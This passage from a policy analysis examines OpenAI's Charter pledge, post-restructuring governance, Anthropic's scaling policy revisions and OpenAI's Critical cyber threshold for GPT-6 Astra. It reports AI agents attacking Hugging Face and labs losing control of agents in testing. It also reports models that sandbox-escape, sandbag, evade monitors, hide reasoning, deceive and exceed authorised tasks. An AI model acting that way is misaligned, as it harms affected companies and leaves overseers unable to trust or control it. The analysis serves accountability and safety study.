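It also isn't clear what "success" means. If it means building AGI at all, several rivals could qualify at once. For example, OpenAI and two rivals could each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI didn't say which rival it would assist. If success means building AGI first, at most one project can have a better-than-even chance, and there may be none. Suppose OpenAI has a 35% chance of building AGI first within two years, and its two rivals have chances of 30% and 25%. There is then a 90% chance that somebody builds AGI in that time, but no rival qualifies. OpenAI could keep racing, even though the pledge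 was meant to prevent a close race near the end of AGI development.

OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so it would have to settle these questions with the rival it was about to help. Such an agreement could also be illegal, since American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete. OpenAI could lawfully stop competing on its own, but it could hardly assist a rival without some agreement. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the companies' public statements as evidence.

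OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause more mildly, as helping other organisations "to advance safety" instead of racing them. Sharing safety research might satisfy that description, but not the words "stop competing".

### Whether the condition holds in late 2026

Several well-informed forecasters, including Shane Legg and the AI Futures Project, now expect AGI or something like it within two years. Their milestones differ from the Charter's, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel was far more cautious. Still, one could reasonably think that someone has a better-than-even chance of building AGI, in a fairly demanding sense, by the end of 2028.

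Anthropic is the obvious candidate for the safety-focused rival in OpenAI's charter, given how much METR thinks Anthropic's progress has sped up. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay arguing that Anthropic already meets the charter's condition because of its safety-focused culture and methods.

OpenAI could reply that Anthropic's commercial interests or safety record disqualify it, or that no single rival's odds are above 50%. It could also point to the words "before we do". In a recent interview cited by Not For Private Gain, Sam Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, OpenAI is ahead and no rival can come close to AGI first.

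A company that is confident about its own progress can therefore treat the pledge as irrelevant, however close its rivals are. Greg Brockman's looser claim that OpenAI had reached AGI supports the same conclusion. The Charter contains no similar promise for when OpenAI leads and a careful rival is a few months behind, although the pressure to skip precautions could be just as strong.

No one outside the labs can say for certain whether the condition holds. The forecasts make the question urgent, but the answer depends mostly on wording choices that OpenAI has never made in public.

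### What the April 2026 principles changed

OpenAI published "Our principles" under Altman's name on 26 April 2026, the day before it and Microsoft announced the amendment that seems to have ended their AGI clause. The principles cover many of the same topics as the Charter but leave out the pledge.

| Subject | Charter, 2018 | "Our principles", April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | AGI that benefits all of humanity | The same |
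| Meaning of AGI | Defined by economically valuable work | Not defined |
| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and start assisting | No pledge, but OpenAI expects to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" at times |
| Main duty | A "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity | No such duty mentioned |
| Concentration of power | Avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate it | Resist it, and make key decisions about AI democratically |
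| Changes | The Charter will guide OpenAI throughout AGI's development | OpenAI will update its positions and explain when, how and why |

The passage on collaboration comes closest to replacing the pledge. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other labs to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This improves on the pledge in one respect, because it depends on unsolved problems rather than on who is ahead. But Altman does not commit OpenAI to it, and he gives no odds, deadline or test for when such a period has begun.

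OpenAI's Charter stayed on its website with the pledge to step aside for a safer project intact, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far in reporting that OpenAI would "no longer step aside". But Altman doesn't mention the Charter in the new principles, despite promising to be open about changes, so readers can't tell whether he meant to replace it or add to it. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI said its work was guided by "five core principles", referring to the new ones.

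In November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. They accepted some restraint, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. But a company that sees competition as protection against concentrated power has a new reason not to hand the lead to a rival.

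All this fits only loosely with the prediction that parties renegotiate a duty before it binds, since OpenAI has neither amended nor repealed the pledge. Perhaps it didn't need to, because a promise that nobody can trigger barely constrains the company.

### The mission's legal role

The word AGI matters legally to OpenAI because it is part of its nonprofit's charitable purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which state that the purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The nonprofit's directors owe their duties to that purpose. Members of the public generally can't sue to enforce it, so state officials must do so. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the charity's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

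OpenAI's mission doesn't mention safety. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company's latest tax filing dropped the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, thinks this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety. OpenAI replied that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". The mission in the 2018 Charter didn't include "safely" either, so the change is smaller than it sounds. Ebrahim's concern still stands, and the two attorneys general tried to address it by adding duties that mention safety.

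#### What the 2025 agreements require

California's conditions are in its Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed the day before it completed its restructuring. Delaware announced similar conditions. The directors of a public benefit corporation can normally decide how to weigh the public interest against shareholders' interests (Claims Journal, 2026). On "safety and security issues", however, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

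The nonprofit also kept its Safety and Security Committee, whose chair, Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the for-profit company's board. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. These powers don't depend on whether a model is AGI, so the committee can stop even an ordinary chatbot it considers dangerous.

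The committee could carry out only part of the Charter's pledge. It can stop a release, but the agreement doesn't clearly let it halt all training and gives it no power to make OpenAI help a competitor. The company's board would probably decide whether to help. The directors would have to ignore the cost to shareholders if they treated this as a safety issue, but could weigh that cost against the mission if they treated it as a business decision. The Charter lists the pledge under "Long-term safety", which supports treating it as a safety issue, but the agreements don't settle the question.

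California also required the for-profit company to publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use to carry out the mission. A Delaware official called this "one of the key concessions", according to the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by the coalition Not For Private Gain. But the coalition adds that the pledge is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to legally bind the company.

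The memorandum identifies the Charter only by its web address, without a date or an attached copy. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission, but the list of changes that require notice doesn't include changes to the Charter. If OpenAI deleted the pledge from that page, it could argue that it was still publishing "the OpenAI Charter". The state would presumably reply that it had relied on the 2025 text, and a court in San Francisco would have to decide.

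#### Who interprets the mission

OpenAI's directors are the first to interpret its mission. By October 2026 the nonprofit had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the for-profit company's board, according to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but other shareholders can remove some of them with a two-thirds vote. The nonprofit will receive more shares if the company's share value rises tenfold within 15 years, which could encourage it to favour speed over caution, according to Not For Private Gain.

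The attorneys general can challenge the directors' interpretation. Under the California agreement, they can also demand information, meet executives every quarter and go to court. The public can't monitor much of this because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee the right of approval.

### The critics' assessment and OpenAI's position

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 of the restructuring commitments. It called OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, usually because it had no public evidence either way. It found three cases of potential noncompliance and didn't declare an outright breach of any commitment. The remaining four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

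Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. Kolter testified in the Musk trial that his committee had formally requested two model delays and caused others by asking for more data, and that nobody had pushed back. The commitments with deadlines were the easiest to check. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it met this condition by appointing Paul Christiano on 9 September.

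The coalition was most concerned about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of its evaluations on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on 4 July. The company patched it and restarted the cyber tests three days later. The directors are supposed to consider only the mission in decisions like these, but nobody outside the company knows whether Kolter's committee heard about these decisions at the time. There is also no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, has its own staff.

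OpenAI sees the division of labour differently. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the for-profit company "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit makes grants. OpenAI has also said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack. In an earlier letter to California, OpenAI (2025) said it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

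Not For Private Gain also asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report on the mission that it still stood by the stop-and-assist pledge and to explain how it was preparing to carry it out. OpenAI doesn't seem to have answered.

### Discretion to act and a duty to act

The best argument for a broad mission is that nobody can list every danger in advance. The officials who negotiated the 2025 agreements probably didn't foresee that hundreds of AI agents would coordinate through an improvised message board and attack another company. A committee limited to named dangers might have had no authority over such an event, but Kolter's committee had it because it can act on any safety problem with OpenAI's models, regardless of what the risk thresholds permit.

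The same breadth lets directors do nothing. Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the delays is a partial answer, but the public doesn't know which models he meant or why his committee held them up. To prove a breach, an outsider would have to show what the directors knew, what they considered, and that their reading of the mission was unreasonable, and almost all of that evidence is inside OpenAI.

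Even a state with subpoena powers says it has had trouble getting this information. In November California sued the nonprofit and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information after admitting it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. Because the suit relies on unfair competition and nuisance law, the state can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what happened, without proving anything about AGI.

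Outsiders are gaining some access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published the same month, announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations would evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models from inside the company. They may be able to show that a safeguard failed, but their assignment does not cover whether the directors put the mission first or whether Anthropic is close enough to AGI to trigger the pledge.

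Vague wording lets a careful committee use its powers against a danger that nobody predicted, but it also lets a careless committee always say that a duty hasn't arisen. OpenAI could keep the broad power and still make the duty easier to check by stating each year which rival it considers closest to AGI, what odds it gives that rival, and why it is or isn't ready to stop competing. It wouldn't have to settle what AGI means, as long as it said which definition it had used.

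## Safety commitments tied to measured capabilities

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that link safeguards to particular dangerous abilities rather than to AGI. OpenAI can avoid interpreting its stop-and-assist pledge, but it had written down in advance what it would do about a model that could break into well-protected computers without human help. In August 2026 it therefore had to decide whether its new model could do this.

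### How an if-then commitment works

A safety commitment tied to a measured capability has four parts: a dangerous ability, a test for it, a safeguard, and a consequence if the safeguard isn't ready. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a fairly clear example. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI tests for this with automated questions about each stage of making a weapon, and can add slower studies by experts or in a laboratory. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse, and can't release it until those protections are good enough.

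A model can trigger this duty even if it is bad at most kinds of work, so nobody has to decide whether it is AGI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that all three labs' policies also set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

It is hard to write safeguards for models that don't exist yet. Announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It had described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above, the levels for the most dangerous models, largely undefined, hoping to fill them in later.

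### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework that ties safety commitments to measured capabilities, and 11 others have followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), had gone through eight versions by May 2026, according to the company's public log (Anthropic, 2026).

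| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Linked abilities to safeguards and implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready | New duties |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and widened an exception for reckless rivals | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and split the AI research threshold in two | More specific |
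| 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Looser |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped the implied pause, turned the strictest safeguards into advice for the industry, and required regular risk reports | Looser on safeguards, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold | Mostly the same |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Let Anthropic's independent trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
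| 3.3, May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear from the log |

Some of the early changes followed small failures. In its first year Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, a lapse it could find and report only because the deadline was exact. It also designed some tests without the safety margin in its policy, a sixfold increase in scale, because its methods couldn't predict that far ahead with confidence. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and concluded that it needed more flexibility and better tracking of its compliance.

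The duties Anthropic tightened were mostly about publishing and consulting, while those it loosened were the most expensive, such as strong security and a halt to development. Simply learning from experience could explain revisions in both directions, but this pattern and its timing suggest that cost may also have mattered. Version 2.2 took effect eight days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

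This fits the prediction that parties renegotiate a duty before it binds them, though a company acting in good faith may not discover that it can't meet a duty until the duty is about to apply.

#### From an entry-level researcher to two years in one

The threshold for AI research changed the most. Version 2.1 set a lower level, at which a model could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", and a higher one, at which it dramatically accelerated AI progress. Once a model reached the lower level, Anthropic had to publish an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them.

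On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower level. The only remaining threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one, which Anthropic had already been using as its working definition of the higher level.

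Anthropic also dropped the affirmative case it had promised. According to Williams and Freund, it now recommends that every developer provide a "strong argument" about safety at this threshold, but commits itself only to pursuing the relevant nonbinding goals in its safety roadmap.

It looks as if Anthropic moved the threshold just as its models reached it, but some evidence supports a more charitable reading. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and it did so for Opus 4.6. It had already begun to replace a requirement that was triggered under uncertain conditions with one that applied to almost every release. This made disclosure more reliable, but Anthropic no longer had to show that it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

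The new threshold was also ambiguous, because version 3.0 didn't make clear whether AI had to double the overall pace of AI progress or only the productivity of researchers. Suppose AI progress normally adds 10 points a year to some index of ability. If researchers become twice as productive but have no more chips for experiments, progress might rise to only 14 points a year. Productivity would have doubled, but the pace of progress would not. In version 3.1 Anthropic said it had meant doubling the overall pace, which is harder to achieve.

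METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with AI causing perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On the same index, progress would have risen from 10 points a year to 20, and AI would account for 8 of the extra 10. AI alone would have raised progress by a factor of 1.8, just short of doubling. A small change in the estimate, or a different baseline from the years 2018 to 2024, could put Anthropic on either side of the doubling threshold.

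Outsiders can't easily check a lab's capability measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even researchers at both organisations, who could see the redacted material, were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence.

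#### The zone of ambiguity

In its February 2026 review, Anthropic admitted that pre-set capability levels were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but nobody could be sure whether they had passed it.

Biology was Anthropic's main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Its models had begun to pass most of the quick, easy tests it could run, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, presumably because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than helping someone produce one. Anthropic supported a large trial involving laboratory work, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

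Anthropic could not rule out that its model had crossed the capability threshold, so it acted as though it had and activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. These included filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous material.

The same uncertainty undermined another purpose of the policy. Anthropic had hoped to use evidence that a model had crossed a threshold to persuade governments and other companies to act too, but uncertain evidence turned out to be a weak argument for action.

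#### Dropping the pause

Under the old policy, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would otherwise pause. Version 3.0 removed this language. Anthropic said that the evidence of danger was too ambiguous to convince others, that the political climate was against regulation, and that a single company could hardly meet the strictest requirements. It cited a RAND report which found that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

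Williams and Freund also note that a company has a financial incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold when the consequences are expensive. Suppose its evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed one. If the consequence is a filter costing $20 million, the company may as well install it. If the consequence is a six-month halt costing $5 billion, everyone involved has a reason to look for another interpretation of the tests. Even honest people can distort the result this way, because an ambiguous test leaves plenty of room to favor one interpretation.

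This probably explains much of the difference between May 2025 and February 2026. The evidence was uncertain both times, but ASL-3 was practical to implement and the later safeguards might not have been.

The critics' best argument is that a promise to pause is useful even if the company might break it, because breaking it would attract scrutiny and possibly regulators. Keeping it would show that the company thought the danger was serious. Publishing a report in which the company acknowledges a high risk but defends releasing the model is unlikely to have the same effect. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and they note that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

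Defenders reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, and the 2024 version extended this exception to any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could have formally kept the promise while using the exception, but that would have tempted it to understate how much risk it was adding. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first, but came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a promise the company wouldn't honor.

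That is a good reason to drop an unrealistic promise, but not to replace it with so little. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or to asking its board before deploying models above some level of capability. Neither required a rival's cooperation. Anthropic did state clearly in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, but that is not a commitment outsiders can enforce.

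### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI scored the danger that remained after safeguards. It could release a model only if the score was "medium" or below, and develop it further only if "high" or below. The April 2025 version instead uses two levels, High and Critical, based on what a model can do without safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too.

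The new rule isn't obviously weaker, since good safeguards could lower a model's score under the old one. But OpenAI replaced a named level of remaining danger with the word "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it was very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had written that it would "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

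| What the 2025 framework provided | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the model is Critical | Announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, and on 1 September that Astra met the threshold |
| Halt development until a Critical standard for safeguards exists | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security rules, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls |
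| Minimise the risk sufficiently during development and before release | Strengthened isolation, monitoring and refusals, judged them sufficient, and released Astra on 3 September |
| Update the framework before any model is Critical (an expectation, not a duty) | Announced a rewrite on 18 August and was still working on new rules on 28 September |

OpenAI interpreted the threshold cautiously. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra broke out of a well-protected browser to take control of the computer running it, and combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control. A lab avoiding the label could have argued that one browser and one operating system aren't "many" critical systems. OpenAI had also begun acting almost four weeks earlier, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the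 threshold.

OpenAI interpreted "halt" less strictly. It didn't stop all work on the model. Broadly, each piece of work could restart once it met the new rules, which is consistent with the commitment if "halt" means stopping only until someone has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. The framework doesn't specify whether "further development" covers every experiment, so a breach would be hard to prove.

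The safeguards still had drawbacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the new monitoring's computing use at roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI also warned that it might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the delay as possibly the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

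But the threshold wasn't the only cause of the delay. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, before it had any findings about Astra. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't monitored those models because it underestimated what they could do. Without that accident, OpenAI might have interpreted its framework more leniently.

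#### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

Some of OpenAI's evidence was good. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra never did.

The framework does not specify whether 91.5% is enough. If each attempt to trick Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time, independently of the others, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. That person would still have to get past OpenAI's filters and account checks, so the real risk was lower, though by how much is a matter of judgment.

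Monitoring a model's visible reasoning had also become a less reliable safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control its visible reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI noted that Astra mostly did this under instruction and was better behaved overall. OpenAI may well have been right to release the model, but the framework would probably also have allowed it to withhold the model on the same evidence.

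#### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It was reportedly more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

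OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover what a model can do. The framework counts good behaviour as one possible safeguard, but doesn't set a score that a model must reach. The clearest example of restraint in OpenAI's record therefore had little to do with a precise public threshold, because outsiders couldn't look up the standard that OpenAI applied.

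On the day of that report, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document their safety evidence before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This duty would apply to every such run, whether or not the model had reached a capability threshold. OpenAI described a full safety case, of the kind used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration.

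### Different lists of dangers

The labs also disagree about which abilities need a threshold. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework in April 2025 because the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025 to the framework it first published in May 2024. It also added more on models that might interfere with their operators' ability to shut them down.

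In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never given a formal threshold. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation. Six months later, OpenAI slowed its most important model because of cyber capabilities. A model like Astra could therefore have triggered the strictest duties at one lab without crossing any cyber threshold at another. Anthropic might still have acted, since its risk reports cover more than the thresholds, but no one could have known from its policy what to expect.

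### Limits based on how well a model predicts text

In late November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Jakub Pachocki had already suggested basing such limits partly on pretraining loss.

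A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a sentence. If it typically gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A better model that gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so in this example it falls from 3 to 2 in base 2.

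Perplexity is attractive because it leaves little to interpret. Two labs that used the same text and method could compare their results to several decimal places. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who calls it "directionally much better than just compute", because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. Publishing the figures also put OpenAI at a disadvantage, since they help competitors see where it stands.

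Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining, so a lab could game the limit by leaving useful material out of pretraining and teaching it afterwards, making the model look weaker when measured than it would be when finished. If labs knew which text the test used, they could also avoid training on anything similar.

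This proposal is about how far AI exceeds people, and perplexity is also a poor measure of that. Language models have predicted text better than people for years, even when they were worse at almost everything else. We can't tell from a perplexity of 4 whether a model is slightly or vastly better than a good scientist. Somebody would have to link each perplexity value to actual abilities, which labs have found hard to test.

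Pachocki's plan would make the trigger precise but leave the required response vague. A lab could measure a model's perplexity exactly and still have wide latitude to decide whether its monitoring was good enough for it to cross the next limit. The idea is worth developing because Pachocki would use other measurements alongside loss, but loss would work better as an early warning than as the limit itself.

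### Where ambiguity led to caution, delay or retreat

These policies can be ambiguous in several ways. A lab may be unsure what a threshold means, whether a model has reached it, what the lab must do if it has, or who should decide.

| What was unclear | Example | What followed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | How many systems a Critical model must be able to break into | Caution: OpenAI applied the label without a long list of targets | OpenAI's models had just attacked Hugging Face |
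| The trigger | When a model has replaced an entry-level researcher | Retreat: Anthropic removed the threshold | It was rewriting the whole policy |
| The test | Whether biology tests show real danger | Caution: Anthropic activated ASL-3 early | The safeguards were affordable |
| The required response | What "halt further development" covers | Delay: OpenAI held back some work for several weeks | The same attack had exposed weak security |
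| The required response | What safeguards ASL-4 would involve | Retreat: Anthropic moved the strictest safeguards into advice for the industry | Competition, politics and technical difficulty |
| The decision-maker | Whose judgment counts in a close case | No clear effect | Company leaders had the final say throughout |

Labs responded to ambiguous triggers and tests in different ways. They were cautious when the safeguard was manageable or an accident had just frightened them, and they retreated when the duty might have stopped them from competing. There are too few cases to separate these influences properly, but the burden of a commitment seems to explain the pattern better than its vagueness does.

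Competition could have led Anthropic to retreat even if its thresholds had been perfectly clear. The company argued that a developer that slowed down alone would fall behind less responsible ones and lose its ability to do safety research. OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception, which allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI may do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must admit the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Such exceptions are reasonable for one company but worrying when several labs have them, because each lab's promise then depends partly on what the least careful lab does.

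The labs showed some restraint despite their rivalry. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some work and that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Altman has also explained to employees three proposals discussed in the industry, but The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would find pacing difficult and that agreement among all the frontier developers would be harder still.

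Politics probably mattered more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Anthropic had designed its highest safeguards on the assumption that governments would help by the time it needed them, and by February 2026 they hadn't. But as Williams and Freund point out, a company that blames a lack of collective action ought to push harder for regulation.

The formal rules on who decides are fairly clear. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. It is less clear who supplies the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Anthropic has given its trust some power over outside reviews, but the company still writes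 the reports and chooses what to redact. Even if the threshold were more exact, the people judging whether a model had crossed it would still work for the company that would bear the consequences.
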